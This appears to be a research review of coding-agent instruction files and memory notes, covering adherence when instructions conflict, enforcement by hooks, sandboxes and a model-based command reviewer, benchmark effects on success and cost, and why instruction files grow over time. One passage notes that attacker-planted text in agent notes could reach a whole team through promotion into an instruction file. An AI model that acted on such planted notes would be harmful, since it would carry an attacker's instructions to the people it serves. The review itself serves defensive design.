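McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, found no detectable difference in how often Claude Code followed an instruction when another file contradicted it. The study covered 1,650 sessions, most of them with a CLAUDE.md that asked for a particular comment at the start of every new or changed function. In the main comparison, the comment appeared in 63.7% of functions when nothing contradicted the instruction and in 64.1% when a line in AGENTS.md did. That line was a general ban on comments inside functions. The CLAUDE.md instruction named the exact comment and gave a reason for it, so the model may have treated it as an exception. Two equally specific rules could have produced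 a different result. The loading order may also have mattered, since AGENTS.md loaded before the main text of CLAUDE.md.

More than a third of the functions lacked the comment even without a conflict. The kind of task mattered more than anything McMillan varied in the files. The agent included the comment in 84.4% of functions when it built a button, but in 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports that agents in real projects also follow instruction files more often than not, but essentially never respect some instructions. An agent breaking a rule is therefore poor evidence that it followed a conflicting note instead.

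*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of which rules models follow when rules in different places conflict. The test covered four kinds of conflict and nine model versions. Overall, the models put system prompts, project files and the user's current instructions ahead of descriptions of tools and skills. This supports the idea that models give project files some authority, but the test did not include agent notes.

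Huang and colleagues also ran a larger benchmark, without planned conflicts, on 12 models. Every model was worse at following rules that went against its usual habits, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. A model may therefore be more likely to follow a note that matches its habits than a file that doesn't.

Bigger sets of explicit ranks may not solve the problem. Pandey cites results from another benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, whose 853 tasks contain conflicting instructions with up to 12 ranks. The best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, resolved 42.7% of the tasks correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 39.5%, although it had scored above 99% on tests with two ranks.

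### Guidance and enforcement

The model can fail to follow any rule it receives as text, so the harness or the operating system has to enforce rules that must always hold. A permission denial makes the harness reject a command before it runs. A sandbox restricts what the agent's commands can reach, and a hook can run a check or block an action.

| Need | Suitable mechanism |
| :--- | :--- |
| Explain the project's structure or preferred style | Instruction file |
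| Keep one developer's habits and preferences | User-level file or agent notes |
| Check indentation or other mechanical style rules | Instruction file plus a linter, a program that checks code |
| Run the full tests before every commit | Hook |
| Block a particular command or file | Permission denial |
| Keep commands away from the network or other folders | Sandbox |

A hook would settle Lendbook's conflict over tests. It would run the full set before a commit and block the commit if any test failed, so the note would do little harm. The agent could still use the quick tests while it worked, which is probably what the developer wanted.

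Anthropic recommends that organisations put rules that need enforcement in managed settings, which the organisation controls. According to its November documentation, even the organisation's CLAUDE.md doesn't load in a session started with all CLAUDE.md loading turned off. Anthropic's June list put blocked commands, sandboxing and login methods in managed settings, and left code style and reminders about handling data to CLAUDE.md.

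Some safety layers depend on a model. Barbaste and colleagues describe four layers in Codex: written rules that allow a command, forbid it or prompt the user; hooks; a reviewer called Guardian; and a sandbox. Guardian is a separate model session that judges commands that would otherwise need the user's approval. It refuses the command if it runs out of time or returns a malformed answer.

Software that enforces rules can detect a forbidden command, but it can't easily tell whether code is "simple" or whether an exception is reasonable. Teams will still need written guidance for most of what they want, and some conflicts will remain.

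### One conflict from start to finish: npm or pnpm

Suppose Lendbook adds a web page written in JavaScript. The team installs packages of reusable code with a program called npm and says so in AGENTS.md. Another program, pnpm, does the same job but uses a different lock file, the file that records exact package versions. One afternoon npm fails on a developer's laptop, and the developer tells Claude Code to use pnpm instead. The developer means this only for that day, but the model saves the instruction as a note. This is quite plausible, because Anthropic gives "always use pnpm, not npm" as an example of something Claude Code stores in auto memory when a user asks it to remember.

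Three weeks later, the developer starts a new session and asks for a calendar on the loans page, which needs a new package.

1. The harness loads AGENTS.md, with its line about npm, and the index of the agent's notes, which contains "feedback_packages.md: use pnpm, not npm". It does not load the note itself or the conversation behind it.
2. The model may open the note. If the note records only the preference, the model can't tell that the request was for one day. The model may also look in the project folder, where npm's lock file shows what the team uses.
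3. The model chooses. If it runs npm, the install follows the team's rule, but the note stays and the conflict can return in the next session. If it runs pnpm, it creates a second lock file, and colleagues could end up with different versions of the same packages. It could also stop and ask.

Asking the human would be the best response if the model can't tell which instruction is current. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) introduces a benchmark for contradictions within stored memory, and one of the abilities it looks for is asking a targeted question about the missing information. However, an agent that runs unattended may have nobody to ask.

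The experiments suggest that npm is more likely, but they can't establish how likely. In Pandey's baseline, models followed the user's memory over the official procedure in 6% to 52% of decided runs, depending on the model, and those models are smaller than the ones in current coding products.

The right remedy depends on what went wrong. Here the note is wrong, so the developer should delete it, which Claude Code allows through its `/memory` command. This removes the cause on that laptop but has no effect on notes on other machines. A more specific line in AGENTS.md, such as "Use npm here, even if a saved note prefers pnpm", would reach everyone on the team, but it is still guidance. If a second lock file would do real damage, the team can block pnpm in its Claude Code settings:

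```
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(pnpm *)"]
  }
}
```

With this rule in place, the harness blocks a direct pnpm command whatever the note contains. The rule may not catch a script that calls pnpm indirectly, and an agent that still has the note may waste a step trying pnpm first. If the team has moved to pnpm, the note is right and the team should update AGENTS.md.

In Codex, the AGENTS.md line would be the better place to start, because OpenAI describes the memory files as generated and advises against relying on manual edits as the main way to control them. Codex users could also run into this conflict without any notes. OpenAI's sample global AGENTS.md includes a preference for pnpm, and anyone who copied it would bring that preference into Lendbook.

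### Promotion and mixed authorship

The example assumes that the line about npm records a team decision, but the agent might have written it. When `/init` drafts a CLAUDE.md, it looks for build commands and conventions in the code and includes relevant parts of rule files for Cursor and Copilot. If the team used `/init`, the agent could have found npm's lock file and written "Use npm" without anyone having considered which package manager to use. Xu and Wu similarly note that many lines in instruction files look like commands but describe the code as it was when someone wrote them.

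The agent's notes can also contain explicit human orders, because a user's "remember this" is saved there. The agent adds the order to the instruction file only if the user asks for that, for example with "add this to CLAUDE.md".

| Event | Who decided | Who chose the wording | Where the text goes |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A developer edits the file | Person | Person | Instruction file |
| A developer runs `/init` | Mostly the agent | Agent | Instruction file |
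| "Add this to CLAUDE.md" | Person | Usually the agent | Instruction file |
| "Remember this" | Person | Usually the agent | Agent notes |
| The agent saves a correction unasked | Agent, from a person's remark | Agent | Agent notes |

A rule that ranked instruction files above the agent's notes would not always put people's instructions ahead of the agent's guesses. The file could contain a line that the agent guessed during `/init`, and the notes could contain something the user had asked it to remember. The rule would favour text that colleagues had the chance to review.

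Promotion, which means moving a statement from the notes into an instruction file, gives them that chance. OpenAI's guide recommends a similar practice, in which a user who corrects a wrong assumption also tells Codex to update AGENTS.md so that the fix persists. Reviewers can request this by tagging `@codex` in a GitHub comment, and teams can schedule regular checks in which Codex looks for missing guidance and suggests additions.

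Lendbook's note about starting the database would be a good one to promote, because it is true for everyone but currently helps only one developer. Promoting the slow-test advice would put it in the same file as the rule it contradicts. A careful reviewer would probably notice the contradiction, but a hurried one might approve the change, and the agent's interpretation of one remark would then become an instruction for the whole team. Text that an attacker had planted in the notes could reach the team the same way.

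Promotion also tends to lose the note's type, its date and any link to a surviving conversation behind it. Version control records who committed the new line, but that person may only have accepted the agent's wording. If the original note remains, it can contradict the file once the team changes the rule, so whoever promotes a note should delete the original. In a CLAUDE.md, the team can record the rule's origin for colleagues in an HTML comment on its own line. Claude Code removes the comment before loading the file, so it takes up no space in the model's context.

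## Does either kind of memory improve the agent's work?

In the controlled tests published by November 2026, instruction files had little measurable effect on whether agents completed their tasks, but they did change how the agents worked. The evidence on agent notes is more divided. GitHub reports clear gains from Copilot Memory, while researchers who tested other memory systems mostly found small gains, no change, or losses. People also spend time maintaining instruction files and deleting bad notes, and the model needs extra computation to process whatever the harness loads.

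### Instruction files and task success

Many of these evaluations borrow their method from SWE-bench, a collection of tasks from real open-source projects. The researchers restore a project to its state before a past pull request, describe the problem to the agent and let it work. They then run tests that the agent hasn't seen, and the agent succeeds if they all pass.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. It used 300 SWE-bench tasks from 11 popular Python projects without instruction files, and 138 tasks collected from 12 less-known Python projects whose developers had committed one. Each of four combinations of agent and model attempted every task once without a file and once with a file that the agent had generated from the code, using a command such as `/init`. On the 138 tasks, each combination also made an attempt with the developers'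 file.

On the 300 SWE-bench tasks, the generated files lowered the average success rate by half a percentage point. The table shows the results for the other 138 tasks.

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
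| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Each agent's rate has a standard error of about four points, so the individual rows are weak evidence. The averages are also consistent with the files having no effect, since differences at least as large as those observed would then still arise 21% of the time for developers' files and 37% of the time for generated files.

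In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) reached a similar result with newer models but far fewer tasks. Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6) attempted 15 tasks and Codex (with GPT-5.5) attempted 17, all from three Python projects, with three attempts per task under each condition. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without a context file and 55.6% with the project's full AGENTS.md in its prompt. Codex succeeded in 58.8% and 56.9%, respectively. In a third condition, the agents could open topic files as needed, which didn't improve Codex's results either.

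This study is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. In Khatri's own simulation, a study of this size would fail to detect even a 30-point effect 43% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri's examination of the failures is more informative. In the near misses, where the agent's code failed only a few tests, the agent usually had the facts it needed but made a mistake in design or wiring. One task required the program to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri reran two of the near misses with both agents, and the real AGENTS.md never turned a failure into a pass. Khatri leaves open whether a file written for the purpose, for example with a rule about when to refresh tokens, could have done so.

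### Files written by developers and files generated by a model

The developers' files beat the generated ones by 4.2 points on average in Gloaguen and colleagues' study. (The paper's introduction gives the relative difference, 7%.) This is the most direct evidence on who should write an instruction file, but it isn't strong. The p-value is 0.038, meaning that a gap this large would arise about 4% of the time if the two kinds of file were equally good. That is significant for a single comparison, but the researchers made four, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

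People also may not have written every line of the developers' files. Gloaguen and colleagues ran an AI-text detector and found these files much less likely to be AI-written than the generated ones, but a developer may still have committed a file that an agent drafted and a person edited.

A further experiment suggests why the generated files did worse. The researchers generated the files as before, then deleted the project's other documentation and reran three of the four combinations, leaving out Claude Code to save money. Without that documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. A generated file seems to be a reasonable substitute for missing documentation, but it adds little to a project that already has some. Developers can contribute rules that aren't written down anywhere else, like Lendbook's ban on editing the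 `migrations/` folder by hand.

Using a stronger model to write the file didn't reliably help. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 wrote files for the two weaker models, success rose by about 2 points on SWE-bench and fell by about 3 on the other tasks. Including more kinds of content may not help either. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had models write AGENTS.md files with every combination of five kinds of content, then rebuild five small Python libraries from those files alone. Files with all five kinds of content didn't reliably produce better code. But rebuilding a library from a description is unusual work, and the study didn't test models without a file.

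These comparisons should not count against agent notes, which can contain things that the agent could not have read in the project.

### Running time and cost

Instruction files have a clearer effect on time and cost, but the studies disagree about whether the files raise or lower them. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Codex (with GPT-5.2-Codex) on 124 small pull requests from 10 projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, median running time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and median output fell from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens, while median input rose by about 3%.

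Lulla and colleagues didn't test whether the resulting code worked. They inspected 50 outputs by hand to check the agent had made a real attempt at the task. This rules out empty or abandoned work, but some of the faster runs could still have been less thorough or less correct.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the other tasks, and developer-written files raised it by about 19%. For Claude Code, developer-written files raised the average from $1.15 to $1.30.

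Much of the extra cost seems to come from agents following the files' instructions, which led them to run more tests and search more of the project. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. When the researchers removed the section on testing from the generated files, GPT-5.2's average cost on the 138 tasks fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success. Many files include overviews of the project's structure, but these did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

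Lendbook's rule about running every test before a commit would raise costs in the same way. The team may still think the rule is worth keeping, because it is meant to catch the occasional change that breaks something unexpected.

A file can also save time by warning the agent about something slow. The AGENTS.md of opshin, one of Khatri's three projects, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with the file in its prompt. Its average running time was about 45 minutes without the file and 34 with it. This result comes from five tasks and could be due to chance, and Codex showed no similar saving. The warning resembles Lendbook's note about slow tests, and the saving shows why an agent or a developer might find such a shortcut attractive.

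Newer models may change the costs. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 5.5 in October 2026 and found that a rules file added about 3 cents to each chain of steps, which was below the 7.8-cent threshold set in advance for a meaningful difference. The study reached no verdict on cost for the other three agents it tested.

### GitHub's tests of Copilot Memory

The most favourable evidence for agent notes comes from GitHub, which sells the feature. In a January 2026 post, it reported A/B tests comparing users with and without memory. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. For code review, 77% of the feedback on Copilot's comments was positive with memory and 75% without. GitHub gives p-values below 0.00001 for both differences.

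GitHub doesn't publish how many users or pull requests the tests included, or how long they ran. A p-value that small implies at least several hundred pull requests and several thousand rated comments in each group, if the groups were similar in size and every item was independent. GitHub also doesn't explain how it assigned users to the groups, which is a bigger problem than chance. A/B tests normally assign users at random, but Copilot Memory was optional at the time. If GitHub compared teams that had turned it on with teams that hadn't, something other than memory could have caused the gap.

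A merge rate measures acceptance more than correctness, because a developer can merge code that contains a bug or reject code that works. GitHub gives no figures for cost, and on speed it reports only that checking the notes' citations added no significant delay.

GitHub ran a separate test on past pull requests. It had agents build up memories from older tasks, deliberately including many from abandoned branches, and then ran code review on a later set. Precision, the share of the reviewer's findings that are right, rose by 3%. Recall, the share of real problems it finds, rose by 4%. These gains are modest, and GitHub again doesn't give the number of pull requests.

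### Independent tests across successive tasks

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 tested whether notes from earlier tasks help with later ones in the same project. Both used add-on memory systems, so they don't directly measure the notes that Claude Code, Codex and Copilot write with their built-in features.

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five add-on memory systems with Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent first worked through a project's earlier tasks in order while the memory system took notes. The researchers then froze the notes and had the agent attempt a new task three times. They blocked web sources that might contain the published fix, because with open web access the agent could look up the answers and completed 93% of tasks without any memory.

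One study used 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory and 50 that it usually completed. The memory systems raised success on the hard tasks from 35.3% to an average of 39.9% when all the earlier tasks were related to the new one. When the history also contained unrelated tasks, the average was 38.8%. On the easy tasks, success without memory was 94.0%. It rose to 94.9% with related history and fell to 93.5% with mixed history.

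Weighted by the hard and easy groups' shares of the full set of 344 tasks, the average gain is about 2.3 points with related history and only about 1 point with mixed history, which is closer to everyday development. The best system, Claude-Mem, reached 42.6% on the hard tasks with a longer project history, while MemOS showed no gain under the same conditions.

Chen and colleagues also read the records of failed attempts at tasks that the agent had always completed without memory. They found 115 failures in which a note had visibly shaped the wrong decision. Most often, the agent had found the right file but applied an old solution to the wrong part of the program.

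Loading the complete records of earlier work, instead of notes about it, cut steps by about 34%. On the hard tasks, this used 2.5 to 5 times as much input text, and success was no higher than with the better memory systems. The researchers suggest that the records save steps because they preserve details that notes leave out, such as failed attempts and test results.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) tested memory under more favourable conditions and still found little benefit. The researchers kept only tasks where a lesson from the project's history had improved the result in trial runs with one model, which left 111 tasks from 90 projects. They then gave the same lessons to five other models. The success rate didn't change for one model and rose by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points for the other four, but none of these gains was clearly distinguishable from zero. All five models needed fewer steps.

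The researchers next tested four existing memory systems, which wrote their own notes from the project's history and selected one for each task. They ran each system with each of three models, and 11 of the 12 combinations scored 0.2 to 5.5 points lower than the same model without memory. Only the largest loss was clearly distinguishable from zero, so the results are better evidence that these systems failed to help than that they did harm.

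In the first part of the experiment, but not the second, the researchers gave the model writing the lessons a description of the later task, so it could emphasise what was relevant. *CoReMem* (2026) points out that a coding agent normally writes its notes before anyone knows what the next task will be. An agent at Lendbook that has just fixed a due date cannot predict whether the next job will involve dates, passwords or the colour of a button. This makes a useful note harder to write, and the memory system also has to find it at the right time.

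### Why the findings differ

One reason is that the studies measure different things. Hidden tests check whether a program behaves correctly, and most will pass whether or not the agent followed the project's conventions, but a person deciding whether to merge a pull request may care a great deal about them. Notes that record a team's preferences could therefore raise GitHub's merge rate without raising a benchmark score. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) shows how much a benchmark score can miss. Depending on how agents saw their own earlier code, success rates ranged from 27.7% to 30.4%, while a measure of duplicated code ranged from 46.7%, when agents saw only the interfaces, to 70.7%, when they saw the full source.

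Many benchmark tasks also need little project knowledge beyond what the agent can find in the code. A file could matter more in a private project with sparse documentation and unusual tools, but none of these studies tested such a project.

Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagreed because they used different agents. A task can show an effect only if the agent sometimes completes it and sometimes fails. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, 6 met that condition for only one agent. This is useful for designing experiments, but it is a weak explanation of the disagreement. Khatri describes Gloaguen and colleagues' study as a test of Claude models, but three of its four combinations used other models. Lulla and colleagues didn't measure correctness, so their results can conflict with Gloaguen and colleagues' only on time and cost.

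Both of those studies ran Codex with a version of GPT-5.2, so task size may be a better explanation. Lulla and colleagues limited their tasks to 100 changed lines. The original solutions to Gloaguen and colleagues' 138 tasks changed 119 lines on average, and one changed nearly 2,000. Lulla and colleagues also selected AGENTS.md files that covered conventions, structure and the project's purpose, and these may have been more useful than average.

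Chance also affects the results. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a different kind of memory, automatic reminders of an agent's latest finding within a task. Agents succeeded in 47 of 98 tasks with the reminders and 48 without them. Repeating the same task under the same conditions changed the outcome about one time in five. With that much variation, a difference of two or three points in a single run of a hundred tasks is very weak evidence that memory made a difference.

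### Testing the two kinds together

The experiment in *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing both kinds of memory. The researchers built a system in which the agent proposes memories and shows which ones it is using, while the developer reviews and edits them and decides where each one applies. They divided 132 participants among this system, automatic memory and developer-maintained Markdown files. Each participant spent two sessions on each of two projects.

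Participants who managed memory jointly with the agent performed significantly better on the tasks than the other two groups. They also did more checking and correcting, but didn't report a heavier workload. This is encouraging for tools that let people approve what an agent remembers. However, the system also let developers adjust the selected memories before each step and interrupt the agent when it went wrong, so the benefit may have come partly from closer supervision. The researchers also designed the system they tested.

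The experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer uses an ordinary CLAUDE.md and Claude Code's auto memory together, which is probably common. To find out, researchers would need to run the same agent on the same series of tasks with neither kind of memory, with each one alone and with both. No such comparison seems to have appeared by November 2026.

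## Why do memory files keep growing?

In every session, the model has to process every line that the harness loads. If developers keep adding lines to an instruction file and rarely remove any, the model has more to process even when the new lines bring no benefit. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measures this growth in public repositories and proposes that it happens because maintainers forget why an instruction is there and then can't safely delete it. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who used language models to write much of the analysis code and reviewed it himself, so its results need independent checking.

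### How much the files grow

Chakrabarti examined every version of the instruction files in 1,867 repositories from the *Agent READMEs* list. A program split each file into individual instructions and matched them across consecutive versions, allowing for small changes in wording. This produced 247,694 instruction lifetimes, each running from the commit that added the instruction to the commit that removed it, or to the end of the file's history. In a hand-checked sample, the program made no false matches and missed about 7% of the true ones.

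The number of instructions in a file grew by 226% on average. Files that started with only a few lines probably raised that average a lot, because the median file grew by just 19%. Of the repositories with more than one version of a file, 64.3% gained instructions and 26.6% lost them. The median file ended with 39 instructions, and one in ten ended with about 131 or more.

Growth slowed over time. The average file was 102.5% above its starting level a quarter of the way through its history, 179.3% halfway through, 205.5% at three quarters and 221.5% at the end. Rewrites may explain some of the slowdown.

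*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) also found more additions than deletions. It counted changes to section headings in pull requests and found 383 additions and 149 deletions for headings about tools and agent configuration. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) gives a small counterexample, in which one company's list of behavioural rules grew from 5 to 18 in three weeks and stayed at 18 in the fourth. However, four weeks and 11 sessions are too few to show that the list had stopped growing.

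Chakrabarti found that 67.2% of instruction disappearances happened in wholesale rewrites, defined as commits that removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12.

He then followed 52 files for ten commits before and after their first rewrite, and reports that they grew faster afterwards, by 4.8% per commit, up from 2.8%. But the files were much larger before the rewrite, so the median file added fewer instructions after it, even at the higher rate. It gained about 21% of its pre-rewrite size in the ten commits before the rewrite and about 12% in the ten commits after. At the end of those ten commits, it was still 61% smaller than before the rewrite.

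### Why deleting is harder than adding

Suppose an agent damaged Lendbook's live database by editing a file in the `migrations/` folder, so a developer added the ban on such edits. Two years later, nobody remembers the incident. A developer who wants a shorter file could delete the ban and wait to see whether the agent repeats the mistake, but the agent wouldn't make it every time, and the next bad edit might be months away.

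Overlapping rules make testing harder. Lendbook's file might contain both "Store every date in UTC" and "Use dates.py for all dates", when dates.py already converts everything to UTC. Removing either rule alone would change nothing, so a developer who tested them separately would conclude that both were unnecessary. But removing both would bring back the wrong due dates. To rule out every such case in a file of n instructions, a developer would have to test up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 550 billion for the median file of 39 instructions. If the reason for a rule is on record, the developer only has to check whether that reason still applies.

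The 550 billion is a worst case, and few teams need proof that their file is as short as possible. They can delete a doubtful line and restore it from version control if something breaks, or check the old commit message for a reason to keep it. Still, the incentives favour keeping the line, because deleting it can cause one conspicuous failure, while an unnecessary line does only a little harm in each session.

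*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* reports that the most active author committed an average of 91% of the changes to a CLAUDE.md file and 96% of those to an AGENTS.md file, so staff turnover is probably not the main reason people forget why an instruction was added. But if an agent drafted those changes, the reasoning may have existed only in a session that has since ended.

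### The deletion hazard and the growth formula

The deletion hazard, h(a), is the probability that someone deletes an instruction at age a, given that it has survived until then. Age here means the number of commits to the file since the instruction's arrival. Chakrabarti models the hazard as a product:

h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a)

Here ρ(a) is the probability that a maintainer can recover the reason for the instruction, and s(a) is the probability that the instruction is unnecessary. If ρ falls by the same proportion with each commit, then ρ(a) = e^(−ba). The data give b = 0.222, so the chance of recovering the reason halves every 3.1 commits (ln 2 ÷ 0.222).

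With the fitted value of 0.072 for s, the hazard is about 5.8% at the first commit after an instruction is added, 4.6% at the second and 3.7% at the third. By the ninth it is below 1%. An instruction's chance of surviving every commit is 0.942 × 0.954 × 0.963 and so on. Because the hazards shrink quickly, this product levels off at 0.745 instead of falling to zero. This limit, S∞, is the share of instructions that nobody ever deletes individually.

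If maintainers add A instructions per commit, the expected number after t commits is:

E|D_t| = A S∞ t + O(1)

The O(1) term stays bounded however long the file exists. With 6 additions per commit, 20 commits add 6 × 0.745 × 20 ≈ 89 instructions net. The bounded term would add about seven more, because the newest instructions haven't yet gone through the commits in which they are most likely to be removed. Six additions per commit is realistic, since it gives a net gain of about 4.5 instructions per commit, and the files in the study gained 4.7 outside wholesale rewrites.

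Under this geometric-decay model, a file grows in a straight line forever. If each instruction instead had a constant chance of being deleted at each commit, the file would eventually level off. With a 3% chance, roughly the study's estimate for the constant-hazard model, a file with six additions per commit would level off at about 200 instructions. After 20 commits, however, it would contain about 91, compared with 96 under geometric decay. The study's 19,267 commits average roughly 11 for each file with more than one version, so "never deleted" extrapolates well beyond the typical file's history.

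The 74.5% figure also leaves out wholesale rewrites, the most common way for instructions to disappear. The calculation stops tracking instructions when a file is rewritten wholesale, so the figure describes a file that nobody rewrites. In the actual histories, about half of the instruction lifetimes had ended by the last recorded version, and two thirds of those ended in rewrites.

### Other explanations for the falling hazard

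The longer a line has survived, the less likely it is to be deleted. We would expect the opposite if outdated requirements were the main cause of deletions. Old lines can still be outdated, though. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three outdated lines in active projects, which had survived 2, 4 and 13 later edits of their files.

Maintainers may also have a fixed amount of time for pruning, which covers a smaller share of a longer file. Chakrabarti found that deletions rose more slowly than file size, which gives this explanation some support. But the deletion rate still fell with age after he controlled for size.

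It is harder to dismiss the explanation that bad instructions are deleted early and good ones remain. Old instructions would then survive because they are useful, and growth might not be a problem. Chakrabarti rejects this explanation because a statistical model of it fits worse than the geometric model, in which an instruction's chance of deletion stays constant as it ages. With his second estimation method, however, the gap is much smaller, with a fit of 0.543 compared with 0.658 for the geometric model. A further test looked for differences between files, so it provides little evidence about differences between instructions in the same file. Even so, the fitted model of this explanation also predicts unlimited growth, though slower than linear.

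Young instructions are the most likely to be deleted, but the histories can't establish that forgetting is the reason. Ordinary drafting could produce the same pattern, because people often revise new text a few times and then leave it alone. Authors also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which is consistent with forgetting, but also with drafting or reluctance to remove a colleague's rule.

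### Recording reasons as comments

Chakrabarti tested the cause more directly by adapting IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of sentences. One language model, the maintainer, had to work out hidden requirements and keep a list of instructions for a second model, which answered the tasks. In each round, a program checked two of the requirements and returned only a vague complaint, for example that the number of sentences was wrong. The maintainer could then add or delete instructions. Between rounds, it kept only the list and, in some versions, its comments.

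Each comment used a fixed form to record the failure behind the instruction, a guess at the requirement, what would disprove the guess, and which guesses had already failed. The harness removed the comments before the second model saw the list. Excess size is how much longer the final list was than the benchmark's own instructions, which averaged 2.2 per case. The table shows the results after 51 rounds in 184 cases.

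| Comments the maintainer could read | Final instructions | Excess size | Requirements met |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| None | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments from a fixed pool | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Its own recorded reasons | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

Recording reasons in comments almost eliminated the excess instructions without lowering the share of requirements met. But that share was still below the 85.6% met with the benchmark's own instructions, so although the maintainers with comments ended up with about the right number of instructions, some were still the wrong ones.

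In a shorter experiment with 64 cases, Chakrabarti separated the effects of writing comments and reading them. He measured excess against a slightly smaller verified minimum. After 15 rounds, lists kept without comments were 56.0% above that minimum, lists whose maintainers could read their own comments were 12.7% above, and lists whose maintainers wrote comments but never saw them again were 35.9% above. Nearly half of the improvement may therefore have come from having to state a reason. A fourth group read comments from unrelated cases. Its lists were the shortest, but they met 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements than the lists with genuine comments, so a short list can mean that the maintainer deleted too much.

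The reduction in size also depended on the comments' fixed form. When maintainers wrote free-form accounts instead, 99.4% of the reduction disappeared. This is discouraging for ordinary teams, whose comments are more likely to be a quick sentence than a list of disproved guesses. An automated search also arrived at the fixed form after trying versions that worked less well, so it may work better on these tasks than on others.

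Stronger models accumulated more instructions. After 15 rounds without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 68% more instructions than the benchmark, Sonnet 5 had 207% more and Opus 5 had 572% more, although Opus 5 met only slightly more requirements than Haiku. Comments reduced the excess for all three, but Opus 5 still ended with more than three times as many instructions as the benchmark. The comparison covers one family of models and a single run, but it suggests that better models won't solve the problem by themselves.

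For the test on real repositories, Chakrabarti chose 11 instruction files that their maintainers had later rewritten. A model read each project's history up to the rewrite and reconstructed a reason for each instruction. A second model then pruned each old file twice, once with these reasons and once without. Another model attempted 37 later tasks with each version of the file, and two more models judged whether its answers followed the instructions in the maintainers' rewritten file.

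| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Original, before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| The maintainers' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The 17.7% improvement in instruction-following in the paper's abstract is a relative gain over pruning without comments, equal to 6.6 percentage points. The gain over leaving the file alone is 2.1 points, which could easily be chance with 11 files. The comments were reconstructed afterward, and ones written at the time might have worked better.

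### Do long files weaken compliance?

Anthropic advises keeping CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because, it says, longer files "reduce adherence". Its *best practices* page also warns that a bloated file makes Claude ignore instructions. Neither source gives measurements. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) found configuration files longer than 200 lines in 42 of the 100 popular projects they examined.

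The most direct test contradicts the warning. McMillan varied the length of CLAUDE.md in the experiment with a required comment. Claude Code included the comment in 60.0% of functions with a 25-line file, 65.2% with 100 lines, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500. The statistical analysis favoured no effect of file length by about ten to one. Moving the rule from the top of a 250-line file to the bottom also made no detectable difference.

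The length of the session seemed to matter more. With each additional function the agent wrote, its odds of including the comment fell by about 5.6% on average, although the pattern varied between tasks. McMillan noticed this only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test.

Those files contained one simple target rule among ordinary project information. A file with many rules that all apply at once could be harder to follow. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) tested an extreme version of this by having GPT-4o mini replace words in meaningless text according to a list of rules. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of its replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when the text was full of words to replace. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), all seven models followed a rule less reliably the further down the list it was.

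The median instruction file has 39 instructions, close to GPT-4o mini's limit, but the comparison could be misleading. A task may not need every instruction. For example, an agent adding a button in Lendbook doesn't need to apply the rules on dates or migrations. GPT-4o mini is also much weaker than the models in current coding products.

Evidence from real commits is mixed. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* found that agents tend to follow an instruction either consistently or never. If length weakened every instruction a little, more of them should fall in between. But the median instruction applied to only three commits, and about a quarter applied to just one, where the rate can only be 0% or 100%.

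The test on 11 real files also gives little support for shortening files. The model followed more instructions with the original files than with the rewrites, which were a quarter as long but still contained every instruction tested. But the choice of tasks favoured the originals, because Chakrabarti kept only tasks on which the original file had led to at least one success.

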